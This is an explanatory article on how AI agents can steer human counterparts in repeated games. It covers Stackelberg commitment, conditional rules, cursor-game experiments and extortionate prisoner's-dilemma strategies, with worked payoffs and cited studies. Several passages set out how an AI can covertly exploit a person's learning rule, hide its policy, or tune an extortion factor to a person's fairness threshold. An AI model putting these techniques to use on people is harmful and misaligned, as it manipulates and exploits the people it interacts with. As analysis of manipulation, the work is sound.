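# How AI agents learn to steer a human counterpart in repeated games

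## Repeated play, learning players and the main equilibria

In a repeated game, the same players face the same strategic situation many times, and each remembers what happened before. Two shops that reset their prices every morning play one, as do a buyer and a seller who haggle over a new delivery each month. Software already plays one side of many such games. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) notes that sellers on Airbnb, eBay, Amazon and Google's advertising market use algorithms to make their decisions. An AI agent is a program that picks its own actions in pursuit of an objective. When it plays repeatedly with a person, it builds up a record of how that person reacts, and it can then steer them, which means choosing actions for their effect on the person's later choices. The person may gain or lose from being steered.

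### A game with two moves each

*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses a game small enough to work through by hand. We can treat the first player as an AI agent and the second as a human. The AI picks U or D and the human picks L or R, each without seeing the other's choice. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Human plays L | Human plays R |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays U | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
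| AI plays D | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

A payoff is what a player receives for an outcome under the rules of the game, say in dollars. A utility function describes how the player values that outcome, which can differ from the payoff. For example, a person who hates unequal splits may value the top right cell at less than the zero dollars it pays them. For now, we assume that both players care only about their own payoffs.

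A best response is the action that gives a player the most utility against what the other player does. The human's best response is L against U and R against D, and in each case it gives the human 1 instead of 0. The AI gets exactly 1 more from U than from D whatever the human does, so a human who works this out expects U and plays L. The outcome UL gives each player 1 and is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone.

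The AI does much better when the human plays R, since both outcomes in the R column give it a higher payoff than either outcome in the L column. But a human who thinks this way will play R only if they expect the AI to play D.

### What commitment adds

Suppose the AI could commit to a move before the human chooses, and the human could see that move and know it was final. If the AI commits to U, the human plays L and the AI earns 1. If it commits to D, the human plays R, and the AI earns 2 and the human 1. The AI therefore gains by giving up U, even though U is better for it against either human move, and the human loses nothing. Game theorists call the player who commits the leader and the other player the follower. A Stackelberg equilibrium is the outcome when the leader makes its best commitment and the follower best-responds. The leader's payoff in this equilibrium is called the Stackelberg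 value.

The AI can do better than committing to D if it can commit to a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. Let q be the probability of D. The human's expected payoff is q from R and 1 − q from L, so R is better for the human when q exceeds one half. When the human plays R, the AI earns an average of 2q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − q, so it does best with the lowest q that still leads the human to choose R. At q = 0.51, the AI earns 2.49 and the human 0.51. As q falls toward one half, these payoffs approach 2.5 and 0.5.

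Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, define the Stackelberg value V in general as the largest u_leader(α, b) over all pairs in which the follower's action b is a best response to the leader's mixed strategy α. At q = 0.5 the human is indifferent, so V reaches 2.5 only under the convention that a follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. The outcome under that convention is called a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, which *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) describes as the most widely used solution concept for these games.

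Ties aside, the best mixed commitment never leaves a leader worse off than Nash play. Conitzer explains that this is because the leader could always commit to its Nash equilibrium strategy. The follower, however, can end up worse off. Here, moving from D to the near-even mix transfers half a unit from the human to the AI. This pushes the human's payoff down to about 0.5, the average a person could guarantee against any AI by tossing a fair coin between L and R.

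### How repetition replaces the announcement

In a single round, the AI gains nothing by saying it will play D. Conitzer points out that the AI would still get 1 more by playing U, and a human who realizes this plays L anyway.

Over many rounds, the human can learn from how the agent acts. A policy is a rule that maps what a player has observed to its next action, and one of the simplest is "play D every time". A human who responds to this policy with L earns nothing. Sooner or later they try R, which earns them 1, and they have reason to keep playing it. Hartline proves the corresponding result for learning algorithms. If a leader plays the same strategy in every round, the learner faces an unchanging environment, and any algorithm whose average regret (its shortfall, in hindsight, against its best single action) shrinks to zero will settle on a best response. Deng and colleagues show that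 over T rounds the leader can secure at least (V − ε)T, for any ε > 0, minus a term that becomes negligible as a share of T. In their proof, the leader shifts its mixed strategy slightly to favour the response it wants, so that every other response earns the learner less. They also show that when the learner has only two actions, as the human does here, the leader's long-run average cannot exceed V, which is 2.5 in this game.

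While the AI is teaching the human to switch away from L, it gets 0 from each round in which it plays D, when U would have given it 1. If the AI always plays D and the human takes k rounds to switch, the AI's total after T rounds is 2(T − k), compared with T from Nash play. The AI therefore comes out ahead only if the game lasts more than 2k rounds.

The near-even mix is also much harder to learn than plain D. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) studies a follower who sees a limited number of the leader's moves and best-responds to the observed frequencies. The paper proves that, for a broad class of games, a leader who plays exactly at the tipping point takes a loss that does not shrink as the follower sees more moves. In the U/D game, for example, when q = 0.5 the human's tally favours U as often as D, however long they watch, so they play L half the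 time and the AI averages 1.5.

The AI can avoid most of this loss by leaving a larger margin between q and 1/2. Suppose the human has watched 100 rounds, follows the tally and tosses a coin on ties. At q = 0.51 the human plays R only about 58% of the time, and the AI can expect roughly 1.65 in the next round, less than the 2 it would get from a human who had watched it play D throughout. At q = 0.6 the human plays R about 98% of the time, and the AI can expect 2.36. Muthukumar and Sahai construct such margins in general and show that the shortfall from V then shrinks towards zero as observations accumulate. In their simulated security games with five targets to defend, the shortfall fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations. A commitment to a single action needs no margin, because every observation of it is the same.

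Once the human is playing R, the AI is still tempted to cheat, because a single U earns it 3 where D earns 2. The later rounds give it a reason not to if one U would send the human back to L for a while. Economists call this reputation. Muthukumar and Sahai trace the theory to the chain-store game, in which an established firm fights early rivals at a loss to discourage later ones, and to limiting results for a patient leader who faces a long line of short-lived followers. The restraint weakens as a known last round approaches.

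An AI agent may be able to commit itself more firmly than a human leader could. Hadfield and Koh (2025) observe in *An Economy of AI Agents* that people who delegate bargaining to an AI could in principle choose its preferences quite freely, which they can rarely do with a human delegate. If a designer added 2 to the agent's utility each time it played D, D would be its best response to both L and R. A human who knew this would play R, and ordinary Nash play would result in (2, 1) in dollars.

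These results are all proved for learners that follow formulas. A person might guess the policy after three rounds or never try R, and the theorems don't limit how long a person would take to learn the policy.

### Three routes to the same choice

In every case so far, the AI's policy makes R the human's best response without changing their tastes or reasoning. Besides a fixed mix of actions, the AI can commit to a rule that makes its action depend on what the human does. The outcome is then a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium.

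An AI can also exploit the way the person learns. A person might settle on R and give it up only after three losing rounds in a row. If the AI repeats the sequence U, U, D, the person never reaches a third straight loss and so never leaves R. The AI then averages 2.67 and the person 0.33. The AI gets more than the Stackelberg value because the person is not best-responding. With D appearing only a third of the time, L would have earned them 0.67. The AI is exploiting the person's learning state, which is the set of stored quantities that experience updates. For this person, it is a count of recent losses. Deng and colleagues note that for a large family of standard algorithms, it is the running total of what each action would have earned. Those totals are nearly enough to predict the next move, and the other player's actions raise and lower them.

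Finally, the interaction could change the human's utility function, which is called a preference shift. If the human comes to enjoy R for its own sake, and this adds 1.5 to their payoff from R, they will choose R even when they are certain the AI will play U. The AI then plays U every time and gets 3 each round.

| AI's policy | Why the human plays as they do | AI's average payoff | Human's average payoff |
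|---|---|---|---|
| Always U | L is the best response (Nash) | 1 | 1 |
| Always D | R is the best response | 2 | 1 |
| D just over half the time | R is the best response, barely | about 2.5 | about 0.5 |
| Repeats U, U, D | The learning rule keeps them on R | 2.67 | 0.33 |
| Always U, after a preference shift | They now like R for itself | 3 | 0 |

In every row after the first, an observer would see the person play R. Telling the routes apart requires some knowledge of the AI's policy and of how the person would respond to a different policy, which is a large part of why experiments in this area are hard to interpret.

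### When steering becomes manipulation

Steering includes acceptable practices such as ordinary teaching and a shop's loyalty discount. To distinguish the objectionable cases, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023) uses four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) explains the first two. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour raises the reward it receives in training. It has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective, even if it has no human-like mind. Intent separates a systematic pattern from an accident. Covertness concerns how far the person is unaware of the way the system is trying to influence them, and harm concerns whether they end up worse off. The definition of manipulation proposed by Carroll et al. leaves out harm. It counts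 a system as manipulative if the system acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly.

Researchers disagree about whether manipulation must be covert. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user cannot see. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* argues that requiring covertness is too strict, because clear cases of manipulation are often not covert. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* treats covertness as a good but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation.

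The U/D game partly supports the objection. If the human is told that the AI repeats U, U, D, they will switch to L in two of every three rounds, so this scheme depends on concealment. If the AI instead plays D with probability 0.51, the human will still play R after being told, because R is still their best response. They may resent the scheme even though nothing is hidden. A workable definition has to cover both cases, so manipulation is best defined as steering that is hidden from the person or that the person would not endorse. By that definition, an AI that openly plays D every round is steering the human but not manipulating them.

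Economists who study learning algorithms define "manipulable" more narrowly. Hartline calls an algorithm manipulable if some leader, in some game, can earn more than the Stackelberg value against it by a margin that does not vanish. By that standard, the near-even mix is not manipulation, because it earns the AI only the Stackelberg value, even though it halves the human's payoff.

### Harm compared with what

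Whether that halving counts as harm depends on the baseline. The human gets 1 under Nash play, so by that baseline the always-D policy is harmless and the near-even mix leaves them 0.5 worse off. If the baseline is no interaction and the human would then get zero, neither policy harms them. If they would instead have had an alternative worth 0.8, the mix harms them. A more demanding baseline is the best payoff the human could have reached under any policy open to the AI. In this game that is also 1, so it gives the same result as the Nash baseline.

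The agreement depends on the particular payoffs. If the human's payoff in the DR cell rises from 1 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, UL is still the Nash equilibrium and still gives payoffs of (1, 1). An AI that plays D with probability 0.6 now earns 2.4, and the human, who plays R, earns 1.2. Both do better than at the Nash equilibrium, but the human gets 0.8 less than the 2 they would get from an AI that always played D. Much of the disagreement over whether a policy is cooperative or exploitative arises because some people have the first comparison in mind and others the second.

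The Nash baseline also has a weakness, because it may describe an outcome that the two players would never have reached. Hartline points out that nobody has a practical method for computing a Nash equilibrium in large games, and that simple learners do not in general converge to one quickly.

When the human's preferences shift, comparing their outcome with any baseline gives a result that depends on whether their old or new utility function is used. The human who has come to enjoy R gets zero dollars from UR but values the outcome at 1.5, compared with 1 under Nash play. They have lost 1 by their old utility function and gained 0.5 by their new one.

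## Policies that change the human's best response

An AI that commits to a fixed action, or to a fixed mix of actions, behaves the same way whatever the human picks. If its action depends on the human's, the human has to judge each option together with the AI's reaction to it. For example, an authority that publishes road tolls by hour and route leaves drivers free to choose, but changes what each choice costs them. *Reverse Stackelberg games, Part I* (Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn, 2012) gives road tolling and electricity pricing as problems that suit this structure.

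The AI follows a rule π that sets its action m according to the human's action h, so that m = π(h). The human's best response to the rule, r(π), is the h that gives them the most utility when the AI answers with π(h). The AI looks for the rule that gives it the most utility when the human plays r(π). That rule and the human's response to it make up the reverse Stackelberg equilibrium. *Incentive Design and Utility Learning via Energy Disaggregation* (2013) splits the search into two steps. The leader (here, the AI) first finds the pair of actions it would pick if it controlled both players, then looks for a rule under which the follower's (the human's) best response is their action in that pair.

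### How much a rule can extract

Suppose the AI in the U/D game sees the human's move before choosing its own. It commits to answering L with D, and to answering R with U 99% of the time and with D otherwise. The human gets 0 from L and an average of 0.01 from R, so R is their best response. The AI averages 2.99, above the 2.5 that its best fixed mix could approach.

*Inverse Stackelberg Solutions for Games with Many Followers* (Averboukh, 2014) proves that a leader with one follower can induce any outcome that gives the follower at least what they could secure against a leader who saw their action and chose the most damaging reply. The proof constructs the leader's rule, which is to play the desired action if the follower complies and the most damaging one otherwise. In the U/D game, the follower's guaranteed minimum is zero, because tossing a coin no longer protects the human once the AI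 can see how it lands. In Averboukh's example, moving from an ordinary Stackelberg solution to a reverse one raises the leader's payoff from 0 to 2 and cuts the follower's from 2 to 0.

Rules of this kind rest on a threat, and carrying it out can lower the AI's own payoff. Each time the human tests the AI with L, the AI must play D and lose 1. Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is another conditional policy. A gentler option is a straight-line rule, where the AI's action shifts in proportion to the human's. The human then faces gradual changes instead of a sudden penalty, and can find their best response by making small adjustments. Such a rule does not always reach the AI's preferred outcome. *Optimal Affine Leader Functions in Reverse Stackelberg Games* (Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for an optimal straight-line rule to exist.

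### A game played with a cursor

*Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2025, *Scientific Reports*) reports three experiments that tested straight-line rules on people. Their 2023 preprint of the same title gives the full design. Each experiment had 20 different participants, recruited online. Participants moved a mouse or a finger to set h anywhere between −1 and 1, while an algorithm set m, which they never saw. A bar on the screen showed their current cost, and they were told to keep it as small as possible.

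The two players had these costs, so lower numbers are better from here on:

c_H(h, m) = ½h² + (7/30)m² − ⅓hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

c_M(h, m) = ½m² + h² − hm

The human's cost c_H is zero at h = 0.1, m = 0.7, and the AI's cost c_M is zero at h = 0, m = 0. The human controls only h and the AI controls only m, so neither can reach its zero-cost point alone.

### Gradient descent on the AI's action

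In the first experiment, the AI used gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in the direction that lowers the cost. With this cost function, each step replaces m with (1 − α)m + αh, where α is the adaptation rate. The AI's action therefore moves towards the human's, slowly if α is small and matching it in a single step if α is 1. Each participant played two 40-second trials at each of seven values of α.

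At α = 0, the AI stayed at m = −0.2. The human's best response to a fixed m is m/3 − 2/15, which is also −0.2 here, and the pair is the game's Nash equilibrium. At α = 1, the AI copied the human, so the human effectively chose both numbers by moving the cursor. With m = h, the human's cost is 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096, which is lowest at h = 0.2. The resulting pair, h = m = 0.2, is a Stackelberg equilibrium with the human as leader.

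As the AI sped up, the participants' median actions moved from the first equilibrium to the second. The human's cost is 0.144 at the first and 0.080 at the second, while the AI's is 0.020 at both. Only the human gained, because an AI that always reacts at once to lower its own cost is predictable enough for the human to lead. Chasnov and colleagues note that the shift would not have occurred if people had also been doing gradient descent on their momentary cost, because changing the relative speeds of two such learners does not change where they settle. People must have been taking account of how the bar looked after the AI had reacted.

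The evidence for the Stackelberg outcome is stronger than the evidence for the Nash outcome. At α = 0, the experimenters fixed the AI at its Nash action, so that condition shows that people best-respond to a constant action, but not that two learning players will find the Nash equilibrium.

### Estimating the human's policy

To learn how the human reacted to it, the AI in the second experiment played the rule m = Lh in one 20-second trial and m = Lh + δ in the next. It divided the change in the human's median action by the change in its own to estimate the human's slope, which is how far h moves when m moves by one unit. The AI then switched to the L that would minimize its cost if that slope stayed the same, and repeated the process ten times.

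The AI starts at L = 1, where the human's predicted slope is −0.2, and raises L to 1.17. The human adjusts to the new rule, which changes their slope and leads the AI to raise L again, to 1.26. The sequence converges to L ≈ 1.35, where the human's slope is about −0.54 and each player's belief about the other's slope is correct. Economists call this a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium. It lies at h ≈ 0.276 and m ≈ 0.373.

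Both players' final slopes did not differ significantly from these predictions. Their actions moved in the predicted direction but still differed slightly from the equilibrium (P = 0.02). The human gained again, but this time the AI lost. At the exact equilibrium, the human's cost falls from 0.080 to 0.060, while the AI's rises from 0.020 to 0.043. The AI's estimates were accurate, but it lost because each update treated the human's slope as fixed, when that slope depended on the AI's own rule.

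### Gradient descent on the AI's policy

In the third experiment, the AI dropped the model of the human and searched over its own rules. It played m = Lh in one trial and m = (L + Δ)h in the next, compared its cost in the two trials, and moved L in the direction that lowered it. It did this ten times, starting from L = 1. All of these rules pass through the AI's optimum, h = 0, m = 0. The AI could compute that point from its own cost function, so it only had to find a slope at which the human would choose to go there.

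To find that slope, we substitute m = Lh into the human's cost. The part proportional to h is (2/15 − (22/75)L)h. Unless the bracket is zero, the human can lower their cost by moving away from h = 0. At L = 5/11 the bracket is zero, and the human's cost becomes (48/121)h² + 12/125, which is lowest at h = 0. If the AI held m at 0, the human would do better by choosing h = −0.133. Under the 5/11 rule, lowering h slightly also lowers m, which raises the human's cost by as much as the change in h reduces it.

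The participants' play shifted from the human-led Stackelberg point towards the AI's optimum, and the change was large and clearly significant. By the end, the human's action (P = 0.07), the AI's action (P = 0.06) and the AI's cost (P = 0.07) did not differ significantly from their values at the optimum. The slope was still significantly above 5/11 (P = 0.01), but this adds very little to the AI's cost. Against a best-responding human, a slope of 0.5 would give the AI a cost below 0.0002.

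These P values are weak evidence that play reached the optimum. The remaining gap in people's actions was about 0.7 standard deviations, and the sample may have been smaller than 20. In this kind of test, the t statistic divided by the effect size is roughly the square root of the number of observations. The figures in the preprint fit 20 people for the second experiment but only about ten for the third. There is stronger evidence for the direction of the effect, because Chasnov and colleagues found it again with a starting slope of zero, with nine locations for the AI's optimum, and with costs that were not quadratic.

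### Who gained depends on the alternative

The cost functions give the following values at each exact equilibrium. No experiment tested the second row, which shows the best the AI could do by committing to a single action.

| AI's policy | Outcome | h, m | Human's cost | AI's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = −0.2 | Nash | −0.2, −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| m = −0.08 | AI-led Stackelberg | −0.16, −0.08 | 0.108 | 0.016 |
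| m = h | Human-led Stackelberg | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| m ≈ 1.35h | Consistent conjectures | 0.276, 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| m = (5/11)h | Reverse Stackelberg | 0, 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

In the third experiment, the AI began by copying the participants, and its learning then raised their cost from 0.080 to 0.096. But 0.096 is still a third lower than their cost at the Nash equilibrium, 0.144. It is also lower than the 0.108 they would have incurred against the AI's best fixed action, so switching from that action to the 5/11 rule would have helped both players. Depending on the game's costs, a conditional rule can therefore leave the follower with almost nothing, as in the U/D game, or better off than under an ordinary commitment.

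### What the participants were able to do

The published abstract describes the third algorithm as "effectively controlling the human's actions", even though people responded optimally to the costs they perceived. That wording is strong, given that people had little chance to do anything else. In each trial of the second and third experiments, the AI's rule was constant, so the participant's task was to find the lowest point on a curve by moving a cursor and watching a bar. The 120 participants in the main and non-quadratic experiments found this undemanding, giving mental demand a median rating of −5 on a scale from −10 to 10. The experiments show that people quickly find their best response to a fixed rule when they get continuous feedback, but not how people behave once they recognize that someone is choosing the rule to steer them.

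Participants in the third experiment would have found it difficult to resist the AI. Their best outcomes lie at steeper slopes, so they might have tried to push L back up by raising the AI's cost whenever it tried a flatter slope. They would have had to accept a taller bar in those trials for the sake of later ones. But they could see neither m nor the AI's cost, and the 20 trials lasted less than seven minutes in total. Chasnov and colleagues acknowledge that a human who also reasoned about policies could reduce the AI's advantage, which could start a regress of each player reasoning about the other, though they did not observe one.

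Participants also had no reason to resist. Everyone received $2 for a session of 10 to 14 minutes, however tall their bar was, so the increase in cost from 0.080 to 0.096 lost them no money. Real stakes might have made people search harder for the lowest cost, which would favour the AI, or made them more willing to accept worse results for a few rounds to discipline it. The experimenters also prescribed the human's cost function. A person's own utility function might include a dislike of unequal outcomes, but these participants could not see the AI's outcome to compare it with their own.

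This is manipulation because m is hidden from the participants, although in theory the steering would work without the concealment. A participant who knew the 5/11 rule and cared only about the bar would still choose h = 0. These experiments do not show whether people would do so after being told the rule.

### Adaptation speed and what people can see

In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) repeated the first experiment with new games in which one or both players controlled two numbers. Each version had 30 participants. A circle replaced the bar, and the AI used five adaptation rates from 0 to 1. As the AI adapted faster, play again moved from near the Nash equilibrium to near the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium, and the human's cost fell.

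The AI's own cost was lowest at an intermediate adaptation rate, α = 0.01, where it was close to the minimum possible value of zero. This was because median play at that rate was about halfway between the two equilibria, where the experimenters had put the AI's optimum. An AI with a different optimum might gain nothing from an intermediate rate. But in this game, an AI that tuned α to lower its own cost would have slowed its adaptation and raised the human's cost. An AI can therefore steer a human through its adaptation rate, even though the rate looks like a technical setting.

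The evidence that a very slow AI leads to the Nash equilibrium is again less secure. In the version where both players controlled two numbers, both of the AI's numbers started at 0.1, close to their Nash equilibrium value of 0.13 and far from their Stackelberg equilibrium value of −0.13. A very slow AI would have stayed near its Nash action for much of a 25-second trial because it started there.

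A separate group of 30 participants also saw the costs of nearby actions, shown as a 7 × 7 grid of shaded dots around the cursor. This map moved their actions back towards the Nash equilibrium, and at α = 0.01 their costs went up. The probable reason is that the map showed costs for the AI's current action, but a fast AI changed its action as the participant moved, so a pale, low-cost dot would darken before they reached it. Isa and colleagues suggest that people relied on the map when they could not anticipate the AI, and on the colour under the cursor when the AI responded quickly. If this is right, people facing a responsive AI need to see what each action will cost after the AI has reacted.

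A difference in sampling rate may confound the comparison between displays. The software took 60 samples per second with the circle and 24 with the map. If the AI updated once per sample, as the written algorithm implies, then in most settings it adapted two and a half times more slowly in real time for people with the map. Slower adaptation would by itself push play towards the Nash equilibrium.

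### Steering without knowing what the person wants

One way to design a rule for someone is to infer their utility function from their behaviour and then calculate their best response. Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025) point out in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* that inferring utility from behaviour is an inverse problem that can be ill-posed, hard to solve or sensitive to the data. The third algorithm of Chasnov and colleagues avoids this problem. The AI needed its own cost function and a record of how its cost changed with L, but not a model of what the human was minimizing. Withholding information about a person's preferences is therefore not enough to protect them from an AI that can test rules and observe the results.

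For a straight-line rule to hold the human at a chosen point, the direct effect of a small move by the human on their own cost must cancel the effect of the AI's reaction to that move. At h = 0, m = 0, the human's cost changes by 2/15 per unit of h and −22/75 per unit of m, so the slope is 5/11. If small changes in m did not affect the human's cost at that point, no slope could offset the human's incentive to move away. The cost must also curve upwards along the line, so that the point is a minimum.

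The same technique can also benefit the human. Isa and colleagues built an algorithm for a game in which both players share one cost, but only the human gets any feedback about it. The intended uses include exoskeletons, which may not be able to measure directly how much energy the wearer is spending. In the simplest version, the cost is ½h² + ½m², where h is the human's action and m is the AI's. The AI keeps an estimate of the best pair of actions and updates it using two kinds of trial. In the first, it holds m at its current estimate, and the human's action becomes the new estimate for h. In the second, it changes m by the same amount as h changes, so that the human can move m towards a value that suits them, and the value m settles at becomes the new estimate for m. If the human best-responds, the estimate for h is correct after one pair of trials, and the error in m then halves with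 each further pair.

In the simplest version, 80 people played ten such pairs from eight starting points, and the AI's guesses quickly approached the human's optimum. The same happened in three versions with more dimensions, each played by 20 people. Isa and colleagues call the prescribed cost function a key limitation, since a person wearing an exoskeleton has their own cost function. Because the human and the AI shared a single cost, the AI had nothing to gain by steering the human away from that optimum.

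## Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Participants in the cursor games could not see how well the AI was doing, so they could not object to its share. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, people know what both players can earn. In each round, both players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). The program's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Human plays C | Human plays D |
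|---|---|---|
| Program plays C | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Program plays D | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, a player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of a one-round game, even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Repetition makes cooperation possible because each player can answer defection with defection. The best-known strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

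Unlike tit-for-tat, which treats both players alike, some equally simple strategies can secure one player an unfair share. Press and Dyson (2012) proved this in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. Researchers had generally assumed that no such strategies existed.

### Forcing a line between the two payoffs

The program only needs to remember the last round. Its policy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, p₁ to p₄, which apply after CC, CD, DC and DD (the program's own move comes first).

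Let v₁ to v₄ be the shares of rounds that end in each of these outcomes. The program cooperates in a share v₁ + v₂ of all rounds. We can also count its cooperation from the policy. Each outcome leads to cooperation in the next round with its own probability, which gives p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄. The two counts cover the same rounds except the first and last, so in a long game they are equal:

(p₁ − 1)v₁ + (p₂ − 1)v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄ = 0

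The human's choices change the four shares but cannot break this equation. Now suppose the designer picks the probabilities so that each of the four coefficients equals x times the program's payoff in that outcome, plus y times the human's payoff, plus a constant z. If A is the program's average payoff and H is the human's, the equation becomes:

xA + yH + z = 0

The program has forced a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs. Press and Dyson reach the same result by showing that a certain determinant is zero, so they call these policies zero-determinant strategies. The argument holds however the human decides, so a longer memory does not let the human break the relation.

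If x is zero, the equation fixes the human's average. For example, a program that cooperates with probabilities 4/5, 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5 holds the human's average at 2 whatever they do. Other probabilities can hold it anywhere from 1 to 3. Press and Dyson suggest that a player could raise and lower this average to reward any chosen pattern in the other's last 1,000 moves, though it would have to change its policy slowly. No program can fix its own average in this way.

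### The extortion factor

An extortionate program forces its average payoff per round, A, and the human's, H, to satisfy A − 1 = χ(H − 1), with χ greater than 1. The 1 on each side is the payoff for mutual defection. The extortion factor χ is the number of units the program gains above that level for every unit the human gains above it.

To build a program with χ = 3, we subtract 1 from both players' payoffs in each of the four outcomes, then subtract three times the human's result from the program's. We divide the four differences by 13 to get the coefficients, then add 1 to the first two to get the program's four probabilities of cooperating.

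| Last round | Program's payoff − 1 | Human's payoff − 1 | First minus 3 × second | Chance that the program cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | −4 | 9/13 |
| CD | −1 | 4 | −13 | 0 |
| DC | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/13 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested a strongly extortionate program on people. It defects in the first round, never cooperates after the human defects, and cooperates somewhat more than half the time after the human cooperates. To the human player, it looks like an erratic version of tit-for-tat.

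If the human always cooperates, the program cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds. The human then averages 21/11, or about 1.91, and the program 41/11, or about 3.73. If the human always defects, so does the program, and both get 1. Any increase in the human's average raises the program's by three times as much. Full cooperation gives the human the highest average possible against this program, so a human who cares only about money does best by always cooperating.

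The program's expected gain above 1 is exactly three times the human's only in an infinitely repeated game, but this relation nearly holds in a short one. By the same counting argument, in a 60-round game the program's expected gain exceeds three times the human's by at most 0.15.

A higher χ gives the program more and the human less. As χ grows, the program's best average approaches 13/3 and the human's approaches 1, so the human's gain from cooperating approaches zero. That limit is the reverse Stackelberg outcome of the repeated game, since a human can always secure 1 by defecting. Like the rules in the previous section, extortion depends on commitment. Against a human who always cooperates, the program could earn 5 a round by always defecting, so extortion and constant cooperation do not form a Nash equilibrium.

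### Giving in or holding out

The best response is not easy to find by trial and error, because the gain from defecting is immediate while the loss comes later and depends on chance. A person who has always cooperated and then defects once gains about 1.64 on average in that round, but loses about 2.26 over the following rounds because the program becomes less likely to cooperate.

Press and Dyson expected people who simply adjust towards higher payoffs to get there anyway. They simulated a player who makes small changes to its strategy that raise its own score, against a program with χ = 5. In every run this player ended up cooperating fully, though Press and Dyson did not prove that it always would. (Agents can also arrive at extortion through training, without anyone programming it.)

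A person who thinks about the opponent's reasoning can also defect on purpose, hurting both sides, in the hope that the opponent will settle for a lower χ. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of some money and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Refusing makes sense only if the opponent might change its policy, because holding out against a fixed program just loses the person money.

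Unless, that is, they care about more than money. Fehr and Schmidt proposed a widely used model of this in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). When the program is ahead, we can write the human's utility as their own average payoff minus a penalty for the gap:

U = H − α(A − H)

The weight α measures how much the person minds being behind. Let g be the human's gain above 1, so that H = 1 + g and A = 1 + χg. Then:

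U = 1 + g[1 − α(χ − 1)]

Cooperating more raises g, but it raises U only if α is below 1/(χ − 1). This threshold is 1/2 for the program with χ = 3 and 2 for a milder program with χ = 1.5, which Hilbe and colleagues also used. Someone with α = 1 would therefore maximize U by cooperating fully with the milder program and defecting every time against the stronger one.

An AI that knew a person's α could set χ just below 1 + 1/α. With α = 1, it could earn almost 3.5 a round and leave the person with about 2.25, an outcome they would barely prefer to mutual defection. Without that knowledge, an AI must weigh a larger share against the risk of refusal. The strong program earns 3.73 from people who give in and the mild one earns 3.31, while both earn 1 from people who refuse. If everyone either gives in or refuses completely, the strong program does better only if at least 85% of those who would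 give in to the mild program would also give in to the strong one.

### Four programs against 60 students

Hilbe and colleagues recruited 60 first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg. Each played 60 rounds against one of four programs and earned €0.10 per unit of payoff. The students did not know how long the game would last and were not told whether their opponent was a person or a computer.

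Two of the programs were extortionate and two were generous. A generous program keeps the two players' average payoffs on a line that passes through the payoff for mutual cooperation. When payoffs fall below that point, the program bears the larger part of the shortfall. In the strong version, it loses three units for every unit the human loses. The table's payoffs for the two extreme ways of playing are calculated from the programs' probabilities, and the last column gives the programs' results in the experiment.

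| Program | Chance of C after CC, CD, DC, DD | Human and program if the human always cooperates | Human and program if the human always defects | Program's average in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | 9/13, 0, 7/13, 0 | 1.91, 3.73 | 1, 1 | 1.92 |
| Mildly extortionate | 6/7, 0, 11/14, 0 | 2.54, 3.31 | 1, 1 | 2.08 |
| Mildly generous | 1, 1/13, 1, 2/13 | 3, 3 | 1.57, 0.86 | 2.35 |
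| Strongly generous | 1, 2/11, 1, 4/11 | 3, 3 | 2.23, 0.69 | 2.37 |

The extortionate programs earned more than their opponents and the generous programs earned less than theirs, but as a group the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. The students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 67.7% against the generous ones. Against the generous programs, their cooperation rose from 53.0% in the first ten rounds to 76.0% in the last ten. Against the extortionate programs, it went from 30.3% to 39.7%, which was not a statistically significant change. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing generous programs.

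Students earned less by holding out against the strongly extortionate program. They took home €17.65 on average, of which €10 was for showing up and €7.65 came from the game, or about 1.28 units a round. Full cooperation would have earned them about €3.80 more. Their resistance also cost the program the equivalent of nearly €11.

Hilbe and colleagues think the students were punishing unfairness. They argue that the four programs were equally complicated and gave similar monetary reasons to cooperate, so slow learning should have held back cooperation equally in all four groups. The table supports their claim about incentives, since switching from constant defection to constant cooperation gains a person 0.91 against the strongly extortionate program and 0.77 against the strongly generous one. More than half of the participants also said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions.

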